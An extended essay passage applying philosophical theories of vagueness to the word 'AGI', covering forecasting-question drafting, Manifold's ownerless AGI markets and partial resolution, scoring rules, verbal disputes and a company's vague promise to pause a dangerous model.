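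A contextualist can treat "borderline" like any other vague word. The subject in the forced march switches from "no" to "unclear" at different models on different days, and on Fara's theory the edge of the borderline region is never between the two models the subject is comparing. This explains why nobody sees the edge. It does not obviously help with Fine's argument, which concerns what one could say about the whole series at once, so the context has no time to change.

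Mark Sainsbury thinks that all of these theories start from the wrong picture. In *Concepts Without Boundaries*, his 1990 inaugural lecture in London, he blames the habit of thinking that a word sorts things into sets. He argues that adding a third set for the borderline cases, or more sets between those, repeats the mistake instead of fixing it.

Sainsbury compares vague words to the colours of the spectrum, where there are obvious reds and obvious oranges but no line between them. He also compares them to magnetic poles, where some objects cling to one pole or the other, while others are pulled by both and join neither cluster. On this view, people learn "AGI" from a few clear examples and contrasts, and apply it to a new system according to how strongly it resembles them. There is no fact about whether Astra is AGI, or even about whether it is a borderline case.

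This is an attractive description of how people talk, and Brockman's "gray, fuzzy thing" is close to it. But it is not clear how Sainsbury should answer the original sorites argument. If "AGI" has no boundary of any kind, the premise that one small step never matters looks true, and the absurd conclusion follows. He can refuse to draw a boundary, but he still has to explain which step in the reasoning fails.

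Wright later came to think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Susanne Bobzien accepts it but denies that it creates a hierarchy of ever finer categories. On her view, every borderline case is also a borderline case of "borderline", and the same holds at every higher order, so nothing is definitely borderline. If she is right, a moderator who annuls a question can never be certain that it was unclear enough to annul.

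### What better drafting can do

Careful drafting can still remove borderline cases. Metaculus could replace its requirement of a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize with a named event in which at least 100 paid judges each talk for 30 minutes with one person and one machine, and at least half of them pick the machine as the human. A few borderline cases would remain, such as a judge whose connection drops after 29 minutes, but they would be rare and would seldom change the result. GPT-4.5's five-minute game, which people argued over, would clearly fail. The higher-order vagueness of "AGI" would not make such cases borderline again, because the new question doesn't contain the word.

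The drafting can't remove the uncertainty about how much the test has to do with AGI. More exact conditions make it more likely that a machine clearly short of AGI will meet them, or that a machine everyone would call AGI will fail one on a technicality. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an exact test, but a company with a strong new model has little commercial reason to make it explore 24 rooms of an old game, so the question could stay open long after people have stopped doubting the answer. The drafting leaves that part of the vagueness to the reader, who has to decide what a Yes would mean.

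Some borderline cases also can't be covered in advance because nobody has thought of them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture in 1945: a definition can be clear for every case we have met and still not settle the next one. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog, predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, which seems very easy to check. After AI systems had proved dozens of theorems, the blogger decided that she had clearly been wrong, but when she went back to score the prediction, she found the matter "a bit more ambiguous" than she had assumed.

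### A named judge

Since question writers can't foresee every case, most finish by naming someone to decide: the author and two experts, the Metaculus administrators, or a panel. Their decision ends the dispute and gives the site a dated verdict for scoring the forecasts.

Whether the committee also ends the regress depends, as it did with OpenAI's board and Microsoft's licence, on whether it has to find the answer or decide it. If it has to find the answer, its ruling on a borderline case is a good reason to stop asking the question, but isn't evidence about the answer. If the ruling is what makes the answer Yes, the committee can't be wrong, but the question is no longer the original one. Justice Robert Jackson made the same observation about the US Supreme Court in 1953, when he wrote that it was infallible only because it was final.

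Forecasters have to predict how the criteria will be applied as well as what AI systems will be able to do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a system will clearly meet the criteria by 2030, a 40% chance that the best system will be a borderline case, and a 30% chance that nothing will come close. If she expects the committee to accept three in four borderline cases, she should forecast 60%. If she then hears that a stricter administrator has taken over, who accepts only one in four, she should forecast 40%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

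This is also why people care who the judge is. A trader on the Manifold market about "weak AGI" refused to bet because "industry experts" would decide, and he thought they were biased. An unbiased judge would have helped only with the clear cases and the difficult ones, because on a borderline case even a judge with no interest in the outcome has to pick an answer.

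## Manifold's ownerless AGI markets and resolving a question in part

A named judge can settle a borderline case only if the judge is still available when it arises. A user called RemNi created a long series of markets on Manifold about whether AGI would arrive before a given year, and in March 2025 a moderator announced that RemNi had deleted the account. The site keeps a departed user's markets open, so several hundred traders had bets that depended on a vague word, with nobody to interpret it. They bet mana, play money that cannot be exchanged for cash, but other people quote the site's prices as forecasts. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reported that Manifold's prices implied about an even chance of AGI before 2028.

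### What the markets asked

Manifold's series of AGI markets has deadlines running to 2048, and every market has the same description. In *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, AGI is an AI that can apply its intelligence "to a wide variety of problems, much like a human being". Such an AI can theoretically perform any intellectual task a person can, and its abilities include learning quickly and from experience. The answer is Yes if "such a system is created and publicly announced" before the deadline.

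This description is vague and sets two different standards, since an AI could handle a wide variety of problems much as a person does and still fail at some task that people manage. In an early comment under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, someone, apparently RemNi, promised to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means and to write a list of criteria if no good one turned up, but the description never got such a list.

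### A Turing test, a remote worker or a share of jobs

The moderator who announced the deletion, who trades as dreev, proposed that RemNi's markets copy Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for the countdown clock on the site's AI page. That market depends on a long Turing test in which everyone tries to expose the machine. As dreev understood it, the judges would be AI experts, the human contestants would have doctorates in science or engineering, and each interview would last for hours. The market's rules were "still in draft form", but he thought a copy was necessary because traders need somebody who can answer their questions.

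Many traders disliked the idea. One had bet on No because RemNi's description didn't depend on a Turing test. Another argued that examiners who know the weaknesses of current systems would fill the test with trick questions, which many people would fail too. A third expected the first AGI to be bad at pretending to be human because it would come from a company that trains its models not to deceive anyone. dreev suggested that everyone at least agreed that an AGI must be able to pass, but one trader said he didn't.

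The next candidate was the "drop-in remote worker", AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's phrase for an AI that a company could hire much as it hires an employee who works from home. A trader objected that a program might replace a programmer on one project without learning quickly or learning from experience, both of which RemNi's description mentions. Somebody then suggested measuring the share of paid remote work that an AI can do, with a threshold such as 50, 90 or 99%. The objection was that the share of jobs AI takes over depends on how fast companies adopt it. One could instead count the jobs an AI is able to do, but that is harder to judge.

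Before making his arguments, dreev disclosed that he was "betting heavily on NO" in the markets. He expected the remote worker definition to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test, so it suited his bets better. He joked that this biased him towards the Turing test, since choosing it would protect him from accusations of bias. The disclosure helped traders, but they still couldn't tell which way his judgment leaned, because a person with a stake can favour their own side or overcorrect against it.

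One trader asked why anyone should change the criteria "just because the creator has left". The moderator answered that nobody wanted to change them, only to define phrases such as "learns quickly" more precisely. The trader was right about the market for 2025, which needed no new definition as long as every system clearly failed to meet the description. In a borderline case, though, a more precise definition moves mana from one group of traders to another.

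### The moderators' ruling

On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, ruled that RemNi's markets would use Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* as a baseline. If the baseline market resolves No for a given year and all earlier years, RemNi's market for that year also resolves No. If it resolves Yes, Manifold's moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty".

The user dreev owns the baseline market and bets in it. He has promised to explain his reasoning and to let somebody else make the final decision "if needed", though he admits that traders have to trust him on what that means. On 30 October, three days before the ruling, the market still carried a warning not to trade until its definition was finished. He had replaced a definition based on remote workers with one based on Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, but hadn't chosen between "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso",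 so the moderators tied one unfinished definition to another.

Under the ruling, a Yes in the baseline market is necessary but not sufficient for a Yes in RemNi's. This works well if a company builds AGI in secret. The system could count in the baseline market, but RemNi's requires a public announcement, which the moderators would check. The ruling works badly if the first AGI is slow and expensive. It might do every intellectual task a person can, but take twice as long and cost ten times as much as hiring someone. Such a system would meet RemNi's description, which is about what a system can do in theory. The baseline market excludes it, so RemNi's market would settle on No without anyone looking at the system.

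Traders gave AGI before 2026 a 1.1% chance on 1 November 2025. On 9 May 2026, the market for AGI before 2027 was still trading at 3%, and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15%. The 2026 market had evidently not resolved Yes, because that would have made the answer to all the later ones Yes too. If traders argue that GPT-6 Astra qualifies, the moderators will look first at dreev's market.

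Like RemNi's markets, Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* lost its owner when its author left. One trader there had been confident that the author cared about actual AGI, but had "no clue" how literally the replacement judges would read the rules.

### Six ways to settle a borderline case

The best system may be a borderline case of AGI when the deadline comes. Each obvious way to settle the market would then fit one theory of vagueness best.

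| How to settle it | Theory | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No unless clearly true | Supervaluationism | The market pays if "AGI has arrived" is true, and a borderline statement isn't true |
| Yes if true on some reading | Subvaluationism | One admissible reading is enough for truth |
| Cancel and refund | Supervaluationism | With no truth value, neither side has won |
| Pay a fraction | Degree theories | The statement is partly true |
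| A judge's best guess | Epistemicism | There is a right answer to guess at |
| Copy another market or a poll | Contextualism | The standard of a particular group at a particular time decides |

A supervaluationist can defend either No or a refund, depending on how the bet is worded. RemNi's markets pay Yes bettors if such a system exists, which favours No. But a market on the opposite statement, that the world will still be without AGI on the same date, would also resolve No in a borderline case, because that statement isn't true either. Someone who bet Yes on the first market and someone who bet Yes on the second could then both lose. If truth on one reading were enough for Yes, both could win. A refund treats the two markets alike, and bookmakers also refund bets when a horse doesn't run.

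Manifold's moderator guide for markets with absent creators comes close to supervaluationism. When the criteria are hard to interpret, moderators should first try to reach the creator, for a couple of months if necessary. If that fails, three moderators must all agree that the case leans far enough towards one answer. Otherwise they cancel the market. Like supervaluationism, this requires unanimity, but the moderators can agree on an answer without thinking the case clear.

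Victor Li, who created Manifold's market on weak AGI, planned instead to follow common sense and the majority of industry experts. He basically expected weak AGI by the deadline but bet on No because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* repeats a poll every year until more than half of respondents say that the year before had AGI. The market is meant to show which meaning of "AGI" people will converge on, so it leaves the standard to future voters. A contextualist would approve, although people betting today may not share those voters' standard.

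### The same forecast at four prices

On Manifold a YES share pays 1 mana if the answer is Yes, and a NO share pays 1 mana if it is No. Suppose traders agree that there is a 20% chance of clear AGI by the deadline, a 40% chance of a borderline case and a 40% chance that AGI will clearly be absent. The fair price of a YES share is the price at which a buyer breaks even on average, ignoring risk and the cost of waiting:

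- If a borderline case counts as No, the share is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.20.
- If it counts as Yes, the share is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60.
- If it pays half, the share is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.40.
- If the site refunds the price *p*, then *p* = 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × *p* + 0.4 × 0. Subtracting 0.4*p* from both sides gives 0.6*p* = 0.2, so *p* is about 0.33.

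The price ranges from 20 to 60% depending on the fixed payment for a borderline case, although everyone agrees about the future of AI. Changing that payment changes the price by the chance of a borderline case times the change in payment.

The refund price is also the chance of clear AGI given that the case isn't borderline, 20 out of 60. Refunds therefore change what the price measures, sometimes drastically. When Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race, one election market on Manifold had an inactive creator and no option for Kamala Harris. The moderators decided to cancel the market and refund traders only if she won. If traders gave Donald Trump a 54% chance, Harris 45% and everyone else 1%, his fair price in that market would have been 54 out of 55, or 98%.

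If a judge is equally likely to say Yes or No about a borderline system, the fair price is 40%, the same as under half payment. But if the system is borderline, a trader who bought Yes at that price gains 10 points for certain under half payment, whereas with a judge they either gain 60 points or lose 40.

Traders in an ownerless market don't know which rule the moderators will apply, and this uncertainty also affects the price. Suppose traders see a 20% chance of a clear Yes and a 40% chance of a borderline case. If the case is borderline, they see a 50% chance that the moderators will settle it as No, a 25% chance of a refund and a 25% chance of half payment. Then *p* = 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.25*p* + 0.25 × 0.5), which gives about 0.28. If they become certain that a borderline case would be settled as No, the price falls to 0.20 without any news about AI. One trader explained a 2025 fall in the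 2027 market in much the same way, saying people had realised the moderators would be "predictably more conservative" than RemNi. Another thought that excitement about OpenAI's o3 model had died down, and the price alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Scoring forecasts against a fraction

Forecasting sites score people as well as paying them, and a half-Yes doesn't spoil the scores, at least for the two most common ones. The Brier score works with an outcome of 0.5 as easily as with 0 or 1. On average, it equals (*f* − *m*)² plus the variance of the outcome, where *f* is the forecast and *m* is the average outcome the forecaster expects. She cannot affect the variance, so she does best by reporting *m*.

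In the example with half payment, the expected fraction *m* is 0.40 and the variance is 0.14. A forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.14, which is better than the 0.18 expected from a forecast of either 20% or 60%. The forecaster should therefore report the expected fraction, 40%, rather than the 20% chance of clear AGI.

The logarithmic score can be extended to fractions. If the outcome is the fraction *y*, the penalty for a forecast *f* is −[*y* ln *f* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *f*)], where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is linear in *y*, so the expected penalty depends only on *m*, the expected value of *y*. It is lowest where *m*/*f* = (1 − *m*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = *m*. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.673 for a forecast of 40%, 0.778 for 20% and 0.754 for 60%. A forecast of exactly 50% on a question that settles at 50% still receives a penalty of 0.693. This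 doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters on the same question, but on average it makes people look worse on questions with borderline outcomes.

Some scoring rules favor the wrong forecast. If the penalty were just the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best forecast in the example would be 50%, the median outcome.

A forecast of an expected fraction also carries less information than it seems to. A value of 40% could mean a 40% chance that the best system will clearly be AGI and a 60% chance that it clearly won't, or certainty that it will be AGI to degree 0.4. These are very different situations for a government preparing for AGI.

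### Manifold's rules for percentages and refunds

A market's creator can settle it at any percentage, an option Manifold calls PARTIAL and used to call PROB. Each YES share then pays that fraction of a mana and each NO share pays the rest. If a market settles at 75%, traders who bought YES below 75% usually profit and those who bought above it usually lose, according to an older Manifold FAQ. The current FAQ recommends settling fully on Yes or No and using a percentage only with "a good justification". It gives no figures for how often creators use percentages or how traders feel about the results, so the evidence on how well they work is anecdotal.

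The site restricts refunds more tightly. In 2024 Astral Codex Ten, a newsletter that often covers prediction markets, carried the announcement that creators could no longer cancel most markets themselves and that only moderators and staff could do so. The rule changed because a refund reverses every trade, including those of people who have already sold. Someone who bought 100 YES shares at 20% and sold them at 50% would lose the 30 mana profit, even if that left the account in debt. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* promises a refund if the case is ambiguous at the deadline, although the FAQ tells creators not to count on one.

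The case against refunds comes mostly from dreev himself, in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*. He imagines a man who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. When none come, the man asks whether "aliens" had to mean extraterrestrials and proposes that everyone take their money back. If this is allowed, he could only have won or broken even. The essay suggests cancelling a market only if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise under either outcome.

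An AGI market fails this test. A borderline system is much more likely if AI has come close to AGI than if progress has stalled, so a refund protects YES buyers from a near miss at the expense of NO buyers. The essay argues for a verdict such as "this counts as 75% YES", calling it very fair if the figure reflects what happened.

### Who chooses the fraction?

Resolving a market to a percentage gives the judge more to decide, so a judge with a stake in the market has more ways to cheat. Suppose a moderator holds 10,000 NO shares. Settling a borderline market at 50% instead of 60% earns him 1,000 extra mana, and nobody could prove that 60% was the right figure. If the market must resolve Yes or No, he can gain far more by cheating and do more harm, because all 10,000 mana depend on the verdict, but traders would notice a plainly wrong verdict on a clear case.

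The judge could use the market's current price as the fraction. But a trader who holds YES shares could then buy more, push the price from 40% to 70%, and raise the payout on all of them. For markets with a missing creator, a comment under *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* suggests using the price from before anyone knew the creator was gone, or better, a panel of moderators who start from the price and can depart from it. Manifold's *Self-resolving* includes advice to use polls, which are mostly but not completely safe from manipulation. The creator of the market on whether the Metaculus list is too weak would probably average the opinions of a couple of AI safety researchers he likes. Averaging limits the effect of one biased person. If one of five judges reports 0 instead of 50, the average falls by 10 points, and a median would often fall by less.

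Another option is to fix the fraction in advance, for example by paying half in every borderline case. Nobody then has to choose between 50 and 60 percent, and traders know the rule when they bet. But the payout jumps by half a mana where the judge thinks the borderline cases begin, and again where they end. Those edges are vague too, so the rule replaces one arbitrary jump with two half as large.

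### Half true, or half each?

Resolving a market at 60% can mean that "AGI has arrived" is true to degree 0.6, or just that both sides will accept that figure. If the YES holders were few and tired of arguing, they might settle for 30%, but the system would be no less of an AGI.

The percentage could also estimate what the creator would have decided, which is what dreev recommends when a creator has disappeared. Suppose the moderators think a system is AGI to degree 0.6 as people ordinarily use the word, but see only a 10% chance that RemNi, whose description is demanding, would have accepted it. Using the degree would resolve the market at 60%, while estimating RemNi's decision would resolve it at 10%. The second method treats the problem as ignorance of what RemNi would decide, which an email from RemNi could remove, but an email couldn't settle a real borderline case.

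Markets on the exact year of AGI are a stricter test of the idea that fractions are degrees of truth. In dreev's baseline market, traders choose a year, and the percentages that winners receive must add up to 100. Suppose "AGI has arrived" is true to degree 0.3 at the end of 2026, 0.7 at the end of 2027 and 1 at the end of 2028. AGI arrived in 2027 if it had arrived by the end of 2027 but not by the end of 2026. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, an "and" sentence is as true as its less true part, so "AGI arrived in 2027" is true to degree 0.7. The same rules give 0.3 for 2026 and 0.3 for 2028. These degrees add up to 1.3, so the payouts would exceed the money available.

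Under Dorothy Edgington's rules, degrees of truth behave like probabilities, and the three years get 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The market can pay these out because they add up to 1. The shares of precisifications on which AGI arrived in each year would also add up to 1, as would an epistemicist's probabilities for where the hidden line falls. A 40% payout for 2027 is therefore compatible with all three theories and doesn't show that anything is 40% true.

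An epistemicist has a separate reason to accept partial resolution. If the hidden answer is equally likely to be Yes or No, paying half a mana per share is always off by half a mana, while guessing is off by either nothing or a whole mana, so the average error is the same. But the average squared error is 0.25 for paying half and 0.5 for guessing, so someone who minds large errors disproportionately more than small ones should pay half.

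Forecasters who mainly want information can avoid choosing a fraction by running two markets. One pays only if AGI has clearly arrived, and the other pays unless AGI has clearly not arrived. In the worked example these would trade at 20% and 60%, and the 40-point difference is the chance of a borderline case, which a single price doesn't show. Someone still has to judge what counts as clear, so RemNi's traders would have needed two judges who stayed to resolve the markets.

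## What the cases share, and where the theory matters

If the best system at a deadline is a borderline case of AGI, Manifold's moderators will have to settle RemNi's markets somehow, and each theory of vagueness suggests a different way to do it. The same goes for the other seven disputes. Each cell in the table gives the verdict that a supporter of the theory would reach on a borderline case, followed by a settlement that suits that verdict.

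| Dispute | Supervaluationism | Epistemicism | Degree theories | Contextualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model was the first AGI, once a clear one exists? | One was, but no particular one. Give a period. | One was, but nobody can know which. Give odds for each date. | Each model is AGI to a slightly higher degree. Publish the curve. | It varies with the comparison. State the comparison. |
| Is Astra AGI? | Neither true nor false. Name a definition. | Yes or no, but nobody can know. Assert neither. | Partly. Report the degree and the function. | Yes in some conversations. Agree on a standard. |
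| Should the panel verify OpenAI's declaration? | No, nor its negation. Authorise the panel to choose. | No. Wait for a clear case. | In part. Scale the payments. | It depends on whose standard applies. Name it in the contract. |
| Does a score of 57% make GPT-5 AGI? | On some cutoffs only. Report all ten scores. | A hidden cutoff decides. Treat the score as evidence. | To a degree. Publish the function. | It depends on the tasks. State them. |
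| Was a champion chess machine intelligent? | Neither. Agree on tests beforehand. | One answer was wrong, unless the word changed. Find out how the machine works. | To a degree. Compare degrees instead of labels. | Both generations may be right. Date the standard. |
| Was the hospital attack a national catastrophe? | Neither. Stipulate a line. | Yes or no, but nobody can know. Stipulate a line. | To a degree. Scale the fines. | To some audiences. Define the word for one purpose. |
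| Has a system met a question's written criteria? | Neither. Annul, or resolve as No. | Yes or no. Take the judge's best guess. | Partly. Settle at a fraction. | It depends on the reader. Name a judge and a date. |
| How should an ownerless market pay? | As if not true. Resolve as No, or refund. | There is a right answer. Guess at it. | In part. Pay a fraction. | By some group's standard. Copy a poll. |

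Each theory implies a verdict, but it does not imply a particular settlement, even if one suits it. A supervaluationist can split the money evenly to end the dispute, and an epistemicist can refund everyone because nobody will ever find out the answer. This is one reason to suspect that the choice of theory matters less than the table suggests.

### Reasons to think it makes no difference

Supporters of all four theories agree that a pocket calculator is not AGI and that the Second World War was a catastrophe. Most of the questions people have had to settle so far were clear cases like these. Metaculus, for example, did not need a theory of vagueness to rule that OpenAI had not claimed GPT-5 was AGI.

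Under all of the theories, nobody can find out that the answer in a borderline case is yes. Under Shapiro's version of contextualism, a speaker's answer can be correct, but only because she gave it and nobody objected, so she could not have found it out beforehand.

Stipulating a definition also works whichever theory is true, as it does in California's law. Words such as "materially contribute" are still somewhat vague, but a legislature can define those too if they cause enough trouble.

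No fact about a machine could favour one theory of vagueness over another. Philosophers who hold different theories can agree on all of Astra's test results. A judge who must rule next week therefore has little reason to wait for them to settle their disagreement.

### Banning the word "AGI"

A more radical way to get by without a theory is to stop using the word. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes this in *Verbal Disputes* as a test of whether people arguing over a word disagree about anything else.

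His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north of the animal, then east, south and west of it. He does not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

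Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. His test is to ban the word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still dispute. The sentence must be part of the original dispute, so that reasonable people who came to agree on it would agree on the rest. Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can probably still disagree about whether he used the knife. If the dispute is about whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to disagree about except how astronomers ought to talk, which Chalmers does not count because it bears on Pluto only through the word.

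The result of the test depends on which two people are arguing. Huang, for example, announced that AGI had arrived, and Marcus disagreed. Without the word "AGI", Huang's post is about the number of chips OpenAI had used and would receive, which Marcus does not dispute. Their disagreement may not be wholly verbal, though, because nobody asked Huang to restate his claim. Marcus has a sentence ready for him to affirm or deny: "Astra can do at least eight of the ten tasks on the list." If Huang affirmed it, they would disagree about a machine, and testers could settle most of the matter. If he denied it and still insisted that AGI had arrived, the rest of the dispute would be about a word.

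Greg Brockman had said more about what he meant, so the test is more useful in his case. He expected AGI to have a high floor across almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Marcus would presumably deny that Astra has one, which leaves a real disagreement. But Brockman also expected AGI to be jagged, so he could concede every failure that Marcus listed and still feel that "we're there". They would then disagree only about the word "AGI". Chalmers allows for such partly verbal disputes.

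Banning the word "AGI" affects the February dispute over the *Nature* comment much less, because that dispute is largely about how much test scores prove. Both sides can argue about that without the word, and watching how high-scoring systems cope with unfamiliar jobs would help to show who is right.

The test also bears on epistemicism. Chalmers imagines two people who both accept the epistemic theory and agree on a man's exact height, but disagree about whether he is tall. By their own theory one of them is right, but Chalmers still classes the dispute as verbal, because they disagree only about where a word's boundary lies. So a hidden boundary for "AGI" would not give two people who agree on all of Astra's abilities any more reason to argue about whether it is AGI.

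Chalmers allows that a dispute about a word can be worth having when something else depends on the word. This is an exception to what Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that calling a dispute merely verbal seems to imply, which is that people ought to declare it over. In a Monty Python sketch, a customer who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. What counts as an argument is a question about a word, but the customer's money depends on it. Chalmers says the same of laws and promises, and of words such as "torture" that change how people feel about an act. "Catastrophe" is probably another such word. Huang and Marcus could have dropped the word "AGI" at any time, but OpenAI and Microsoft could not drop it while the clause was in force.

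### Bargaining over the word

One variant of Chalmers's test replaces the disputed word with two new ones. If "AGI-1" means what Huang has in mind and "AGI-2" means what Marcus has in mind, both men might accept that AGI-1 has arrived and AGI-2 has not. But each would probably still want the word "AGI" for his own version, because investors, officials and newspapers respond to that word.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, examine disputes of this sort, starting from a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals who, like him, use "good" as a general term of praise, but apply it to different people and actions. Philosophers have often argued that "good" must mean the same for both, since the missionary and the cannibals plainly disagree. Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. In *Metalinguistic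 Negotiation*, they explain that speakers can disagree without asserting conflicting things, because they are negotiating how to use a word, which may involve deciding which concept it should express or how to make a vague term precise.

This fits Marcus's complaint about a "takeover" by "corporate fiat" quite well, since people who think a claim is false don't usually talk about takeovers. It also fits Huang's silence about definitions, since a seller who gets the public to call his customer's product AGI benefits without having to defend a definition.

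But a negotiation needs something to make one outcome better than another. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two lexicographers could negotiate over the entry for "AGI" without caring what anybody does about AI, and two regulators could agree on every word and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have released Astra. So the fact that Huang and Marcus are negotiating doesn't show whether they disagree about values, or which ones. That depends on what each wants to happen once the public accepts his use of the word.

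*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* is more pessimistic, drawing on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Gallie thought that competent users disagree endlessly about some terms from politics, art and morality because applying them both describes and praises. "Intelligence" has several of the marks he listed. It is a term of praise with many parts, new cases can change how people apply it, and rival parties know that others contest it. Because "intelligence" partly fits Gallie's account, the 2026 paper predicts that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the disagreement.

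The paper leaves open whether "AGI" meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether the rival sides recognise a shared model example. The only obvious candidate is the human mind, and people disagree about which of its features matter. Evidence could also, in principle, end the dispute, since a machine that did all intellectual work better than anyone, learned faster from less and needed no supervision would satisfy even Joscha Bach. It is hard to think of a government that everyone would have to call just. "AGI" therefore seems less contested than "justice", at least when applied to the most capable machines.

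The paper's practical proposal doesn't depend on this. It recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. The OpenAI–Microsoft clause does fairly badly on these questions. Both companies had billions at stake, and outsiders could not read the definition, let alone check its use. The independent panel improved only the certification. The paper also scores how well rival families of definitions support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported it. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and nobody has yet independently repeated it.

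### Prices, proof and panels

The choice of theory matters to people who must act on a borderline case. In the earlier example with a 40% chance of a borderline system, the fair price of a YES share ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on what the market paid if the system was borderline. If the moderators reason from a theory of vagueness, traders should want to know which one.

A trader's own theory of vagueness does matter, because it affects how confident they should be in a statement they know to be borderline. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, works out the appropriate confidence for different theorists. Someone who thinks the statement neither true nor false should have no confidence in it or its negation. Someone who thinks it both true and false should have full confidence in both. A degree theorist's confidence should match the statement's degree of truth.

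These numbers are odd guides to betting. A YES share and a NO share together pay 1 mana when the market resolves, so a trader who offered nothing for either would pass up a guaranteed profit, and one who paid a full mana for each would be sure to lose a mana. Only the degree theorist's numbers, such as 0.6 for YES and 0.4 for NO, make sensible prices. The other theorists have to bet on what the moderators will decide instead of on whether AGI has arrived, and so should the degree theorist if the moderators don't pay out fractions of a mana.

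The choice of theory also changes what a claimant must prove. If a contract pays out when "AGI has arrived", a supervaluationist requires the claimant to show that the system is AGI on every admissible definition, while a subvaluationist requires only one. On the epistemicist view, neither side can ever prove its case when the system is borderline, so the side with the burden of proof loses. Drafters can avoid this by specifying which party wins borderline cases, though few seem to do so.

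The theories also differ on what a panel can claim for its ruling, which an epistemicist treats as an opinion and a supervaluationist treats as a choice. If the ruling is an opinion, a reviewing court could reasonably ask whether it was correct. If it is a choice, the court should ask only whether the panel had the power to make it and made it honestly.

List and colleagues mention Grinsell's 2019 suggestion that vagueness in language results from combining many people's judgments into one. If he is right, a panel that votes on a borderline system does on a small scale what all speakers do together. Voting would then be a natural method, but a vote by five experts would still not show what millions of speakers mean.

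### If catastrophic capability, then pause

The theories differ most over promises with vague conditions. Suppose an AI company has promised, "If a model has catastrophic capability, we will pause work on it until we have safeguards." Its newest model can carry out most but not all of an attack that would kill dozens of people. Testing is complete and everyone accepts the results, but the model is still a borderline case of catastrophic capability.

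Williams discusses a similar problem. At a party, a man said something to Mary about voting for her. He remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous, and he was neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. He has since learned that another candidate, Fred, has much better policies. It is unclear whether he promised, and therefore whether he ought to vote for Mary. In the company's case, the promise is clear but its condition is vague. Williams points out that this creates the same difficulty, using the example of a contract to install a water pipe "safely".

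To compare the theories, suppose that pausing does 40 units of harm to the company and its customers, and that breaking the promise does 100, including the danger to the public.

| | The model has catastrophic capability | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | −40 | −40 |
| Continue | −100 | 0 |

An epistemicist treats this as a gamble. If the company thinks it 50% likely that the model is over the hidden line, continuing has an expected loss of 50, so the company should pause. The same holds for any probability above 40%. Williams thinks that uncertainty about facts should affect what one does, but uncertainty about what is valuable should not, and it is debatable which kind the company faces. If its uncertainty is about value, the loss from continuing is either 100 or nothing, and the company cannot know which.

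A degree theorist does the same arithmetic for a different reason. If the model has catastrophic capability to degree 0.5, continuing breaks the promise to degree 0.5, which is a loss of 50. The company knows it is half breaking its promise, so it isn't gambling.

For a supervaluationist the wording matters. Williams illustrates this with a bower bird, which likes blue things. One might value an outcome by how many blue things it contains, or by how many things it contains of which it is true that they are blue. In classical logic the two counts are equal. If borderline statements are neither true nor false, a greenish-blue fork leaves the first count unsettled and adds nothing to the second. So if the company promised to pause if it is *true* that a model has catastrophic capability, and the model is a borderline case, it may continue. It could not truthfully announce that the model lacks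 the capability, because that isn't true either. A subvaluationist who read the same promise would have to pause, because for her the borderline statement is both true and false.

Without the word "true", it is unsettled whether the company must pause. Williams proposes that in such cases one may do anything not clearly forbidden, but must make up one's mind. If the company continues, it thereby judges that abilities like these are not catastrophic, and should treat later models accordingly.

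Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, explains why consistency matters. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine from which a person called Omega will emerge, and it is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. He can sensibly pay $100 now so that Omega gets thousands, or refuse. But he can't sensibly pay the $100 and then sell the investment back for $50, because he would end up $50 poorer whether or not he is Omega.

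The company can make a related mistake with two equally capable models by pausing one and continuing with the other. If such models have catastrophic capability, the total loss is 140, compared with 80 for pausing both. If they don't, the loss is 40, compared with zero for continuing with both. So however one draws the line, the company could have done better. On Williams's view, the decision-maker therefore rules out any way of drawing the line that would make an earlier choice wrong, much as a court follows its own precedents.

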